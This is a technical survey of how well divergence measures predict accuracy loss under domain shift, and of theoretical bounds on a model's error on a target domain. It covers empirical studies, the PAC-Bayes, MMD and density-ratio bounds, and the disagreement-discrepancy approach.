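Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues compared 12 measures of divergence across 130 combinations of source and target. They trained DistilBERT on each source for one of three tasks, then correlated its loss of performance on the other domains with each measure. Four of the measures show the range of results:

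| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Finding names in text | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (one version) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure predicted lost accuracy best on every task, and cosine distance, though popular, was nearly useless. Even the better correlations leave much unexplained, since at a correlation of 0.5 a straight-line fit accounts for only a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy. The samples were also small. Five sentiment domains give 20 source-target pairs, so when the measured correlation is 0.71, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, even if the pairs were independent.

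Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues also checked whether their datasets were distinct domains. By most measures, many texts were closer to another dataset than to the rest of their own. They warned that other differences between datasets, such as the share of each label, could explain some of the correlations.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, covering seven language tasks, 21 models and over 14,000 shifts. They measured the loss in two ways. The **source drop** is a model's score on the source minus its score on the target. The **target drop** is the target score of a model trained on the target minus the target score of the model trained on the source. They measured divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies, which is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance.

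The table gives their results for fine-tuned models, which are pretrained models that they trained further on source examples. Scores run from 0 to 100. The correlations compare rankings, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Task | Average divergence | Average drop in score | Correlation with source drop | Correlation with target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
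| Sentiment about particular aspects | 0.27 | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment | 0.23 | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.32 | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Writing titles | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Summarising | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Answering questions | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Writing questions | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The same average divergence, 0.27, accompanied a loss of 23 points in one task and less than 0.2 points in another. The correlation between divergence and loss within a task tended to be higher in tasks with larger losses. The question tasks used Wikipedia articles on topics such as history and technology, and models trained on one topic did nearly as well on another, so there was almost no loss to predict.

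Calderon and colleagues also tested large language models, including GPT-4, with four examples from the source domain in the prompt and no further training. No average correlation between divergence and either drop exceeded 0.26. The source has little influence on a model that sees only four examples from it, so this result is weak evidence about models that learn the whole task from source data.

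*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares the prompts that people send to language models across periods, user groups and regions. It also tests three models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families against a stronger reference model. On average, the models lost 44% of the comparisons when the period changed, and 88% when the user group or the region changed. Performance therefore fell under all three kinds of shift, but three averages are too few to show how closely the loss tracks the measured distance.

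### The features that the distance compares

In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) varied the features while keeping the rest of the calculation the same. They trained image and text classifiers on data from one country and tested them on data from another. Their distance comes from **optimal transport**, which matches the source's data points to the target's so that the total dissimilarity between matched points is as small as possible. They compared this distance with a version of the target drop, the relative loss of accuracy against a model trained in the target country.

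The table shows the strength of the rank correlations. In every case a larger distance went with a larger loss.

| What the distance compares | Flickr photos | Flickr captions | Satellite images | Photos of everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image or text features | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Features of the location (GeoCLIP) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
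| Geographic distance | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

GeoCLIP is a network that turns a latitude and longitude into features. A distance based on these features requires no images or captions from the target country, yet it tracked lost accuracy about as well as a distance based on the data's own features on two datasets and better on the other two. The correlations may therefore come largely from general similarities between countries, such as climate and buildings, which would affect many models in the same way. GeoCLIP was also trained on Flickr photos with known locations, which may have helped it on the two Flickr datasets.

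With other features, the relationship can reverse. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tests programs that detect AI-written text. The researchers used three measures of the distance between several language models' writing and the ChatGPT text used for training, and compared these with how much worse each detector became at ranking machine text above human text. All three distances correlated negatively with this loss, although the researchers had expected more distant models to be harder to detect. One possible reason is that the distances don't show whether a model's writing differs from ChatGPT's by resembling human writing more, which makes detection harder, or less, which makes it easier.

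### From a trend to a single prediction

A developer usually wants to know the error on one target domain. The developer can fit a straight line relating distance to lost accuracy across past pairs of domains, then use it to predict the lost accuracy on a new target. If the line explains a share R² of the variation in lost accuracy, the typical prediction error is √(1 − R²) times the error from ignoring distance and always predicting the average.

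For the combined features in the table above, Zhang and colleagues report an R² of 0.56 for Flickr photos and 0.15 for everyday objects. The fitted line therefore reduces the typical prediction error to 66% of its original size for the photos and 92% for the objects. These figures come from the same pairs used to fit the line, so predictions for new countries could be worse.

The trend can still help with choosing among sources, because that requires only a ranking. Zhang and colleagues used China, Brazil and the United States as targets and limited training to 2,000 images. They got higher accuracy from source countries close to the target than from countries picked at random. When the United States was the target, Canada was the closest source by every version of the distance, and training on five countries gave lower accuracy than training on fewer.

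Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested individual predictions of accuracy. They took 12 types of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied artificial corruptions to the images. For each measure of distance, they fitted a line that predicted the loss of accuracy, then used it to predict accuracy on new datasets and reported the average size of the error.

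The distances predicted accuracy well when the new datasets had other kinds of artificial corruption. Predictions that assumed no loss of accuracy were off by 33 percentage points on average. Predictions based on the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of two sets of features, were off by 3.9 points.

The same approach did much worse on natural shifts, such as sketches, artistic renderings and video frames. Assuming that accuracy would not drop gave an error of 23 percentage points, and estimates from a domain classifier were not significantly better. The best distance, maximum mean discrepancy, gave an error of 10 points, so if it predicted 70% accuracy, the true accuracy would typically be about 60% or 80%. Using the change in the model's average confidence instead of a distance gave an error of 5 points.

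To predict accuracy from a distance, a developer has to learn how the two are related from shifts with known labels. Guillory and colleagues suggest two explanations for why these predictions fail on natural shifts. The distances may mainly capture information about artificial changes, or a relationship learned from artificial changes may not apply to natural ones. In either case, a strong correlation within one family of shifts does not make predictions reliable for another family.

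### How hard the target is in itself

Some targets are hard for every model, even one trained on them. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a model that scores 90 on its source and 75 on each of two targets, B and C. A model trained on B would score 80 on B, and a model trained on C would score 70 on C. The source drop, measured from the model's score on its source, is 15 points for both targets, but the target drop, measured from the score of a model trained on the target, is 5 points for B and −5 for C, where the transferred model does better than the one trained on C.

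The source drop equals the target drop plus the **in-domain difference**, which is the score of a model trained and tested on the source minus the score of one trained and tested on the target. For fine-tuned models, the in-domain difference had a rank correlation with the source drop of 0.86 or more in five of the seven tasks. In those tasks, the divergence's correlation with the source drop was at most 0.09.

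This comparison favors the in-domain difference, which is part of the source drop by definition, so the two would correlate even if the target drop were random. Computing the in-domain difference also requires enough labeled target data to train a model. Still, the comparison shows that a large source drop often reflects a harder target domain more than a failure to transfer.

The bound accounts for the difficulty of the target through λ, which is at least as large as the lowest target error in H, rather than through the divergence. Feng and Tian's version of the bound uses the best classifier for the target as its reference. It limits the target drop instead of the source drop and does not contain λ. This fits the results of the sentiment task, where divergence correlates more strongly with the target drop (0.73) than with the source drop (0.43).

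Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, found that difficulty had the same influence when the developer uses target labels to train a pretrained network further. They ran over 42,000 experiments on 16 image datasets. When both the images and the categories changed, networks tended to reach higher accuracy on more distant targets. A dataset with few categories can be easy even if its images look nothing like the source's.

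The distances predicted final accuracy better when Sorkhei and colleagues kept the same 345 categories and changed only the style of the pictures. In general, the distances were even better at predicting how much a pretrained network gained over one that started from random values. Comparing two networks on the same target removes much of the effect of the target's difficulty.

Only one of the 24 methods compared had a positive correlation with performance in every experiment. It uses the pretrained network's features to classify some of the target's labelled images by their nearest neighbours among the others, and takes the resulting accuracy as its prediction. This directly measures how hard the target is for those features, and it requires target labels.

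Some signs of difficulty may be measurable without labels. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) measures how widely a model's internal representations of different texts are spread. The researchers grouped test questions so that the model answered a known share of each group correctly. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one test set, the average spread was 0.076 in groups with 30% of answers correct and 0.089 in groups with all correct. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it rose only from 0.190 to 0.194, a change not much larger than the sampling error. Because the two models' values differ so much, a developer would need labelled examples for the particular model to estimate its accuracy from the spread.

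### Splitting a drop between inputs and labels

Input divergence also does not measure any loss that comes from a change in the labelling rule. A developer who has some target labels can estimate the size of that loss with the method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023).

The labelling rules can be compared only on inputs that occur in both domains. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution C, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p_S(x) and p_T(x) are the probabilities of an input x in the two domains, its probability under C is proportional to

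p_S(x) · p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x))

Let r_S(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong about x under the source's labelling rule, and r_T(x) the same under the target's. The change in error then splits into three parts:

ε_T − ε_S = (E_C[r_S] − E_S[r_S]) + (E_C[r_T] − E_C[r_S]) + (E_T[r_T] − E_C[r_T])

Only the inputs change in the first and last brackets, and only the labelling rule changes in the middle one. The intermediate terms cancel, so the three brackets always add up to the full change.

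A spam filter on three kinds of message serves as an example:

| | Personal mail | Newsletters | Invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Share of target | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of shared distribution | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Error rate under source labels | 0 | 10% | – |
| Error rate under target labels | 0 | 50% | 30% |

The filter's error is 2.5% on the source and 27.5% on the target. On the shared distribution, it is wrong on 4% of messages under the source's labels and 20% under the target's. Of the 25-point rise, 1.5 points therefore come from a larger share of newsletters, 16 from the new user labeling newsletters differently, and 7.5 from moving to a mailbox where half the messages are invitations.

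In practice nobody knows the source and target distributions, p_S and p_T, so Cai and colleagues train a domain classifier and use its probabilities to re-weight the labelled examples from both domains. This takes fewer target labels than training a new model would.

One test of the method used models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. A model trained on West Virginia was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. Education was deliberately left out of the data, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in how the recorded features relate to employment. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. With education added, a new model trained on West Virginia reached 70% in Maryland.

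The split between changed inputs and changed labelling therefore depends on which features the data contain. A difference in education between the states counts as changed inputs if education is recorded and as changed labelling if it is not. A divergence computed from the recorded features also leaves out education when it is not recorded.

In two other cases, changes in the inputs caused most of the drop in accuracy, and the relative sizes of the two input terms suggested different remedies. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under reached 66% accuracy on the general population, mainly because its training data included no older people. A new model trained on more people of all ages reached 73%. In the second case, the training data included older people but over-represented young people, and re-weighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

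### How often the labelling part dominates

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method in 2023 to census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of domains with a drop of more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, changed labelling accounted for over half of the drop. Their selected cases include:

| Data | Source and target | Drop in points | Share from changed labelling |
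|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers constructed the last case to get a large change in inputs, because changed labelling dominated most of the natural shifts. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of this work, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and changed labelling is still the most common kind of shift.

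Neither version tests whether a divergence correlates with the drop in accuracy. On data like these, a divergence between inputs could track the drop only if inputs and labelling tend to change together, as they may between places with very different economies.

Images are probably different. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which tests models on 7,650 shifts between places in census data, gives the usual reason. People label pictures consistently, and a picture of a cat contains nearly everything needed to label it. Tables leave out variables that affect the outcome, such as some of those that determine a person's income in census data. Divergence would then be a better guide to lost accuracy for images than for tables, if it is measured on features that keep the relevant information.

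Changing a network's features can move the accuracy loss from one part to the other. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One had ordinary training and the other had domain-adversarial training. The domain-adversarial network lost less accuracy to changes in the distribution of its features, but much more to changes in the relationship between features and labels, and it was no more accurate on the later images.

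All these figures are averages over a whole target, so they can hide failures within it. If a filter's error falls by 2 points for 90% of users and rises by 18 points for the rest, the average does not change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the two-way split to look for such groups. An expert first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss that matter in practice. The method then checks whether changed inputs or changed labelling produced a group that exceeds both limits, and searches for the variables responsible.

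## Other measures of shift and the values they give for neural networks

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 published bounds on target error. Most keep the form of Theorem 2, the sum of a source error, a measure of shift and a term that depends on target labels, and are meant to fix one of its weaknesses. A few multiply the source error instead of adding to it.

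### Comparing the best classifier of each domain

Theorem 2 gave a bound of 30% in the earlier example of identical domains, where the true error was 10%, because λ counts the best classifier's errors twice. In *Domain Adaptation: Learning Bounds and Algorithms* (2009), Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh remove the double counting. Let h_S be the classifier in H with the lowest source error and h_T the one with the lowest target error. Then

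ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + ε_S(h, h_S) + ½d + ε_S(h_S, h_T)

The proof starts from the fact that h is wrong on the target only where h_T is wrong or h and h_T disagree. The rate at which they disagree on the target is at most ½d higher than on the source. By the triangle inequality, their disagreement on the source is at most the disagreement between h and h_S plus that between h_S and h_T. For losses other than right-or-wrong error, ½d is replaced by the **discrepancy distance**, the largest change between domains in the average loss between two members of H.

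In the example with identical domains, h, h_S and h_T can all be the same classifier, so the new bound is exactly 10%. But it can be much worse than Theorem 2. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in both domains, and h_0.5 labels the source perfectly. In the target, inputs below 0.5 always have label 1, and inputs above 0.5 have label 1 with probability 51%. The best target threshold is then h_1, whose error of 0.245 is only slightly less than the 0.255 of h_0.5. These classifiers disagree on half of the inputs, so the new bound for h_0.5 is 0.245 + 0.5 = 0.745. Theorem 2 gives 0.255, the exact error. Neither bound is better in general. The new one also has two terms that depend on target labels, ε_T(h_T) and the disagreement between h_S and h_T.

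Mansour and colleagues also replaced the VC dimension with **Rademacher complexity**, which measures how well a class fits random noise on the actual sample:

R = (2/m) · E[ sup |σ₁h(x₁) + … + σ_m h(x_m)| ]

where each σ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin, and the supremum is over all h in H. For each of the two samples, the correction to ½d is then 4R plus a small term for confidence. This can be far below the VC correction when the inputs leave the class little room to vary. It doesn't help a network that can memorise arbitrary labels, as Liu and He's did with 3,000 images. Such a network can return 1 exactly where σ is +1, or exactly where it is −1, so R is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous.

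### One rival instead of a worst pair

The proof of Theorem 2 needs only one disagreement, between the classifier h under study and the ideal joint classifier h*. The divergence covers every pair in H. Several later bounds keep h fixed and search for a single rival h′:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d_h + λ, where ½d_h = sup |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)| over all h′ in H

A localized version restricts the search further, to rival rules whose source error is at most r. The proof still works as long as h* is among them. An earlier example shows how much each restriction can reduce the measured shift. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, target inputs are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, the correct rule is h_0.5, and the learner chose h_0.45, which has a source error of 0.05 and a target error of 0.25.

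| Disagreements considered | Largest change | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any two thresholds | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| h_0.45 and any threshold | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| h_0.45 and thresholds with source error up to 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| h_0.45 and thresholds with source error 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The last row is exact, but using it requires knowing that h* makes no source errors. Breitholtz and Johansson class localized bounds as intractable for neural networks, because a suitable subset of classifiers is hard to find. (A 2023 bound by Rosenfeld and Garg trains one critic to play the rival and drops λ, at the price of an assumption that *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) spells out: no labelling rule that actually occurs may differ from the model more sharply than the critic does.)

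Searching for one rival also suits the way people train networks. A 2019 paper by Yuchen Zhang and colleagues combines it with a margin loss, which depends on how far the score of the chosen label exceeds the others, and so gives training a smoother quantity to work with than a count of disagreements. Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, start from a mismatch between theory and practice. Researchers justified domain-adversarial training by the H∆H-divergence, but what the training reduces is closer to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. That is one of the **f-divergences**, which average a function of the ratio between the two distributions:

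D_φ = E_T[ φ( p_S(x) / p_T(x) ) ]

Here φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(r) = ½|r − 1| gives the total variation distance, and φ(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Acuna and colleagues replace ½d with a one-rival version of D_φ.

Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, found a mistake in the supporting theory. Acuna and colleagues had argued that their measure never exceeds the full f-divergence, but the argument fails because the measure contains an absolute value, which their own training algorithm leaves out. Wang and Mao's replacement, in its KL form, is

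ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + √(2D_h) + λ

For right-or-wrong errors, D_h is the largest value over all rivals h′ of

a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

where a is the disagreement between h and h′ on the target and b their disagreement on the source. As a guarantee this is weaker than the simple one-rival bound, since √(2D_h) is always at least twice ½d_h. In the threshold example the worst rival is h_0.6, with a = 0.75 and b = 0.15. That gives D_h ≈ 0.90 and a penalty of 1.34, so the bound is vacuous. The gain is in training: Wang and Mao report higher target accuracy than the earlier method on three standard benchmarks.

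All these bounds keep λ, or something like it.

### Averages over many classifiers

The **PAC-Bayes** approach (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces the worst case over H with an average. The learner chooses a probability distribution ρ over H rather than a single classifier, and draws a new classifier from ρ for each input. The bound limits the average error of these draws. A majority vote of the classifiers has at most twice that average error, because the vote is wrong only where at least half the classifiers are.

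Draw two classifiers from ρ. For two labels, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other right. Their two errors therefore add up to their disagreement plus twice the probability that both are wrong. Averaging over draws gives, in either domain,

ε(ρ) = ½ dis(ρ) + e(ρ)

where dis is the average disagreement and e the probability of a shared mistake. Subtracting this identity for the source from the one for the target leads to the bound of Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers*:

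ε_T(ρ) ≤ ε_S(ρ) + ½|dis_T(ρ) − dis_S(ρ)| + |e_T(ρ) − e_S(ρ)|

The change in average disagreement is at most ½d. A developer can estimate this change by running sampled classifiers on unlabelled inputs, without a search. The last term of the bound replaces λ and still depends on target labels.

Suppose that pairs of spam filters drawn from ρ disagree on 10% of source mail and 30% of target mail, and are both wrong on 2% of source mail. The average error of the filters is half their disagreement rate plus the rate of shared mistakes, so the source error is 5% + 2% = 7%, and the target error is 15% plus the unknown rate of shared mistakes on target mail. Shared mistakes can occur only on the 70% of target messages where the filters agree, so the target error is between 15% and 85%. The lower limit can be found without labels and is already above the source error, but reducing the upper limit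 requires an assumption about the labels.

### Distances that need no search through H

**Integral probability metrics** avoid the search for a worst pair or a worst rival by fixing a family F of functions in advance and measuring how much the average of any of them can change:

D_F = sup |E_T[g(x)] − E_S[g(x)]| over all g in F

Suppose covariate shift holds, and let g(x) be the probability that h is wrong about x. If g belongs to F, then ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D_F, with no λ term.

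For some families, D_F has a simple formula. The **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) uses a similarity score k, which is typically 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

where x and x′ are independent source inputs, and z and z′ independent target inputs. The MMD is large when inputs resemble others from their own domain more than inputs from the other one. Its family F contains functions whose size and smoothness k limits. The **Wasserstein distance** W₁ is the average distance between matched inputs under optimal transport. Its family contains the functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, so if the error probability changes by at most L per unit, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L·W₁.

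The weak point is the smoothness assumption. Suppose all source inputs are at 0.499, all target inputs are at 0.501, the correct rule is h_0.6, and the learner has chosen h_0.5. The distance between the domains is only 0.002, but the source error is 0 and the target error is 1, because h_0.5 changes its answer between the two points. L would have to be at least 500 for the bound to hold. Breitholtz and Johansson compare this assumption to that of a small λ, because no test can confirm smoothness unless the two domains overlap. Most published bounds of this type include a λ-like term instead of assuming smoothness.

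A measure that is easy to compute can still give inaccurate estimates. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that two samples from the same bell-shaped distribution appear further apart as the number of features grows, though the true distance is 0. With n features and N examples, this excess shrinks only as N^(−1/n), so for 20 features, halving it takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for it by splitting each sample in two. The distance between halves of the same domain reflects only sampling noise, so they subtract its square from the squared distance between the domains.

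### Bounds that multiply the source error

An additive bound includes its shift term in full even if the source error is zero. The density-ratio inequality from earlier has no such term. Under covariate shift, if every target input can occur in the source and the ratio w(x) is never more than W, it gives

ε_T(h) ≤ W · ε_S(h)

If the density ratio is at most W = 5 and the source error is 0.02, the multiplicative bound on the target error is 0.10. An additive bound for the same domains can reach 0.82, because ½d can be as large as 0.8 when the density ratio is allowed to reach 5. Halving the source error to 0.01 halves the multiplicative bound to 0.05 but lowers that additive bound only to 0.81.

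Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, apply the ratio only to the part of the error that unlabelled data can't reveal. In the notation above,

ε_T(ρ) ≤ ½ dis_T(ρ) + W · e_S(ρ)

The spam filters disagree on 30% of target mail and share mistakes on 2% of source mail, so W = 5 gives 0.30/2 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.25. Multiplying the whole source error of 7% by W would give 0.35.

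A few rare inputs can make the maximum ratio large, so Germain and colleagues also allow averages of powers of the ratio. One version replaces W · e_S with √(E_S[w²]) · √e_S. Suppose w is 100 on one source input in 10,000 and about 0.99 on the rest, and e_S = 0.02. The maximum ratio gives 2.0, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1, while the averaged version gives 0.20.

### Inputs the source never produces

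The inequality ε_T ≤ W · ε_S fails when some target inputs cannot occur in the source. Suppose source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, target inputs are uniform between 0.2 and 1.2, h_1 is the correct rule in both domains, and the learner has chosen h_1.2. The density ratio is at most 1 on inputs that the source can produce, and the source error is 0, so the inequality would guarantee a target error of 0. The actual target error is 0.2, because h_1.2 is wrong about every input from 1 to 1.2.

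The repair is to add the share u of target inputs that the source cannot produce:

ε_T(h) ≤ W · ε_S(h) + u

Here u = 0.2 and the bound is exact. Germain and colleagues add a similar term, the worst error that any classifier in H could make on those inputs. Mansour and colleagues prove that re-weighting the source examples can't bring ½d below the largest share of target inputs in any disagreement region that contains no source examples. That share is 0.2 here.

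Giving the missing inputs a tiny source probability makes u zero but W very large. If the stretch above 1 held one source input in a million and 20% of target inputs, the ratio there would be 200,000, and the bound would be vacuous for any source error above five in a million. Small differences in many features can also produce large ratios. If each of 100 independent features has some value that is 10% more common in the target than in the source, an input with all of those values is 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 times as probable in the target.

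Steve Hanneke and Samory Kpotufe's 2019 work on **transfer exponents** refines the ratio by comparing errors instead of probabilities. In the simplest case, one classifier in H is the best in both domains. The excess error of h is the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best classifier, and the condition is that, for every h in H,

(excess target error)^κ ≤ C · (excess source error)

κ = 1 corresponds to a density-ratio bound with C in place of W, and a larger κ means source accuracy carries over less well to the target. The condition can hold even if the domains don't overlap fully. With the inputs above and h_0.5 as the correct rule, a threshold beyond 1 is wrong on half of the source inputs and at most 70% of the target inputs, so κ = 1 and C = 1.4 satisfy the condition for every threshold. For h_0.55, which has a source error of 0.05, this gives a target error of at most 0.07,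 compared with 0.25 from Theorem 2. If h_1 is the correct rule, no C and κ satisfy the condition, because h_1.2 has excess error on the target but none on the source. The constants therefore depend on the target's labelling rule as well as its inputs.

### Which bounds can be computed at all

Breitholtz and Johansson asked which of the 25 bounds could serve as a guarantee for a neural network, assuming covariate shift and a source that can produce every target input. Even under these assumptions, 22 of the bounds contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels. They judged the divergence tractable for neural networks in nine bounds, including two of the three without such a term. None of the 25 papers contained a full calculation of its own bound, though some contained partial ones.

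They then evaluated four bounds, all in PAC-Bayes form:

- the additive bound of Germain and colleagues, for which they used target labels to compute the last term
- the multiplicative bound of Germain and colleagues
- an MMD bound
- an importance-weighting bound, which multiplies each source mistake by its density ratio

Two tasks were built to meet the conditions. The first used the MNIST digit images and MNIST-M, which has the same kind of digits blended with patches of photographs. In the source, MNIST-M supplied one twelfth of the zeros, two twelfths of the ones, and so on up to ten twelfths of the nines. The target contained the remaining images, and the networks had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The second task was to recognise chest X-rays with no finding. The source combined one hospital collection with 20% of another, and the target was the remaining 80% of the second collection.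 The largest density ratio was about 11 in both tasks. For the X-rays, this is because images from the second collection make up 9% of the source and all of the target.

With ordinary PAC-Bayes methods, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks.

### Why shift and sample size compound

A PAC-Bayes bound compares ρ with a prior distribution π, which the developer must fix without using the data that later evaluate the bound. Breitholtz and Johansson's importance-weighting bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

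ε_T(ρ) ≤ (1/γ) · (weighted error on the source sample) + W · ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)m )

Here m is the number of labelled examples, γ is a constant between 0 and 1, and KL(ρ‖π) measures how far ρ has moved from π. The last term is the usual penalty for a finite sample, multiplied by W. The underlying theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, but a weighted mistake can count as much as W, so the proof divides the losses by W, applies the theorem and multiplies the result by W. The factor W also reflects a real shortage of information, since inputs that are common in the target may be rare in the source sample, and a few chance successes on them can make the weighted error look much too low.

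For networks, ρ and π are usually bell-shaped distributions of the same width, centred on two sets of weights. KL(ρ‖π) is then the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03, m = 40,000, γ = ½ and δ = 0.05. Moving the weights a distance of 10 from a random starting point, or a distance of 1 from a partly trained network, would give these penalties:

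| Centre of the prior | KL(ρ‖π) | Penalty without shift | Penalty with W = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 55,556 | 2.78 | 30.6 |
| Partly trained network | 556 | 0.028 | 0.31 |

A **data-dependent prior** uses the second option. Breitholtz and Johansson trained a network for one pass over part of the source data and centred π on the result. They then continued training on all the source data to obtain ρ, and evaluated the bound only on the examples not used for π. The better prior lowers an additive bound by the amount it reduces the penalty, and a multiplicative bound by W times that amount.

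### What the better priors achieved

With data-dependent priors, some of the bounds fell below 1 on both tasks. Breitholtz and Johansson show the values only in plots, but the ranking is clear. The additive bound was the lowest, closely followed by importance weighting. The multiplicative bound was generally higher because it applies the largest ratio to every shared mistake, including those on inputs that are rarer in the target. The MMD bound started high because the distance between the two sets of images was large, and training could not reduce that distance.

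The additive bound's lead is less impressive than it looks. If ρ puts almost all its weight on one network, two networks drawn from it hardly ever disagree, and the mistakes they share are that one network's mistakes. The last term then becomes |ε_T − ε_S|, and the bound amounts to little more than saying that the target error is at most the source error plus the difference between them. Breitholtz and Johansson could compute that term only because they had the target labels.

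Importance weighting therefore gave the best bound that a developer could compute, and it showed that useful guarantees for networks are possible. But the researchers knew the density ratios exactly, and they warn that even small errors in estimated ratios could matter a great deal. The guarantee also covers a network drawn at random from ρ, not one finished network. And the bounds were a poor guide to when to stop training. They didn't generally reach their lowest value when target error was lowest, because KL(ρ‖π) kept growing as the weights moved away from the prior.

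### Newer computed bounds

Conformal prediction builds prediction sets that are meant to include the correct label at a promised rate. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled target inputs to bound how much the true rate can differ from the promised rate after a shift. The calculation depends on how well the model's scores fit the correct label, which is unknown for target inputs, so the method brackets the unknown scores between a lower and an upper distribution. According to the paper, the resulting bounds can be relatively loose when nothing is known about the shift.

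Chen and Xia bound the error itself, and cover changes in labelling as well as inputs. Their method pairs source inputs with target inputs by optimal transport, with a slight penalty that makes the best pairing unique. It then compares the labels within each pair. If the error is the absolute difference between prediction and label, and the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance,

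ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L · D_x + D_y

where D_x is the transport distance, including the penalty, and D_y is the average difference between paired labels. Unlike the difference between two labelling rules at the same input, D_y is well defined even when the domains have no inputs in common.

One test used data from a contest to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. A small network trained on 60 enzyme families made predictions for 120 others, and the estimated bounds were mostly just above the measured errors. The estimates also tracked the error during training for digits whose colours shift between domains. They were looser for PACS, a collection of images of objects in different artistic styles, but still followed the trend.

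These estimates aren't guarantees, because they add no margin for sampling error. Computing D_y also requires labelled target data, so the method is more useful for explaining an error already measured. For the enzymes, Chen and Xia attribute the failure to generalise mainly to D_y, meaning that similar inputs from different families had different correct answers.

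## Bounding one model's error with a critic that disagrees with it

Importance weighting gave the best computable bound in Breitholtz and Johansson's comparison, but it needs accurate density ratios. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) derives a bound that needs only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Like the one-rival bounds, it fixes the classifier h and involves a search for a single critic, but it has no λ term.

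### From an identity to a bound

The **disagreement discrepancy** between two classifiers is their disagreement on the target minus their disagreement on the source:

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

It is negative when the two disagree less often on the target. Suppose that one rule f gives the correct label for every input in both domains. The error of h is then its disagreement with f, so

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, f)

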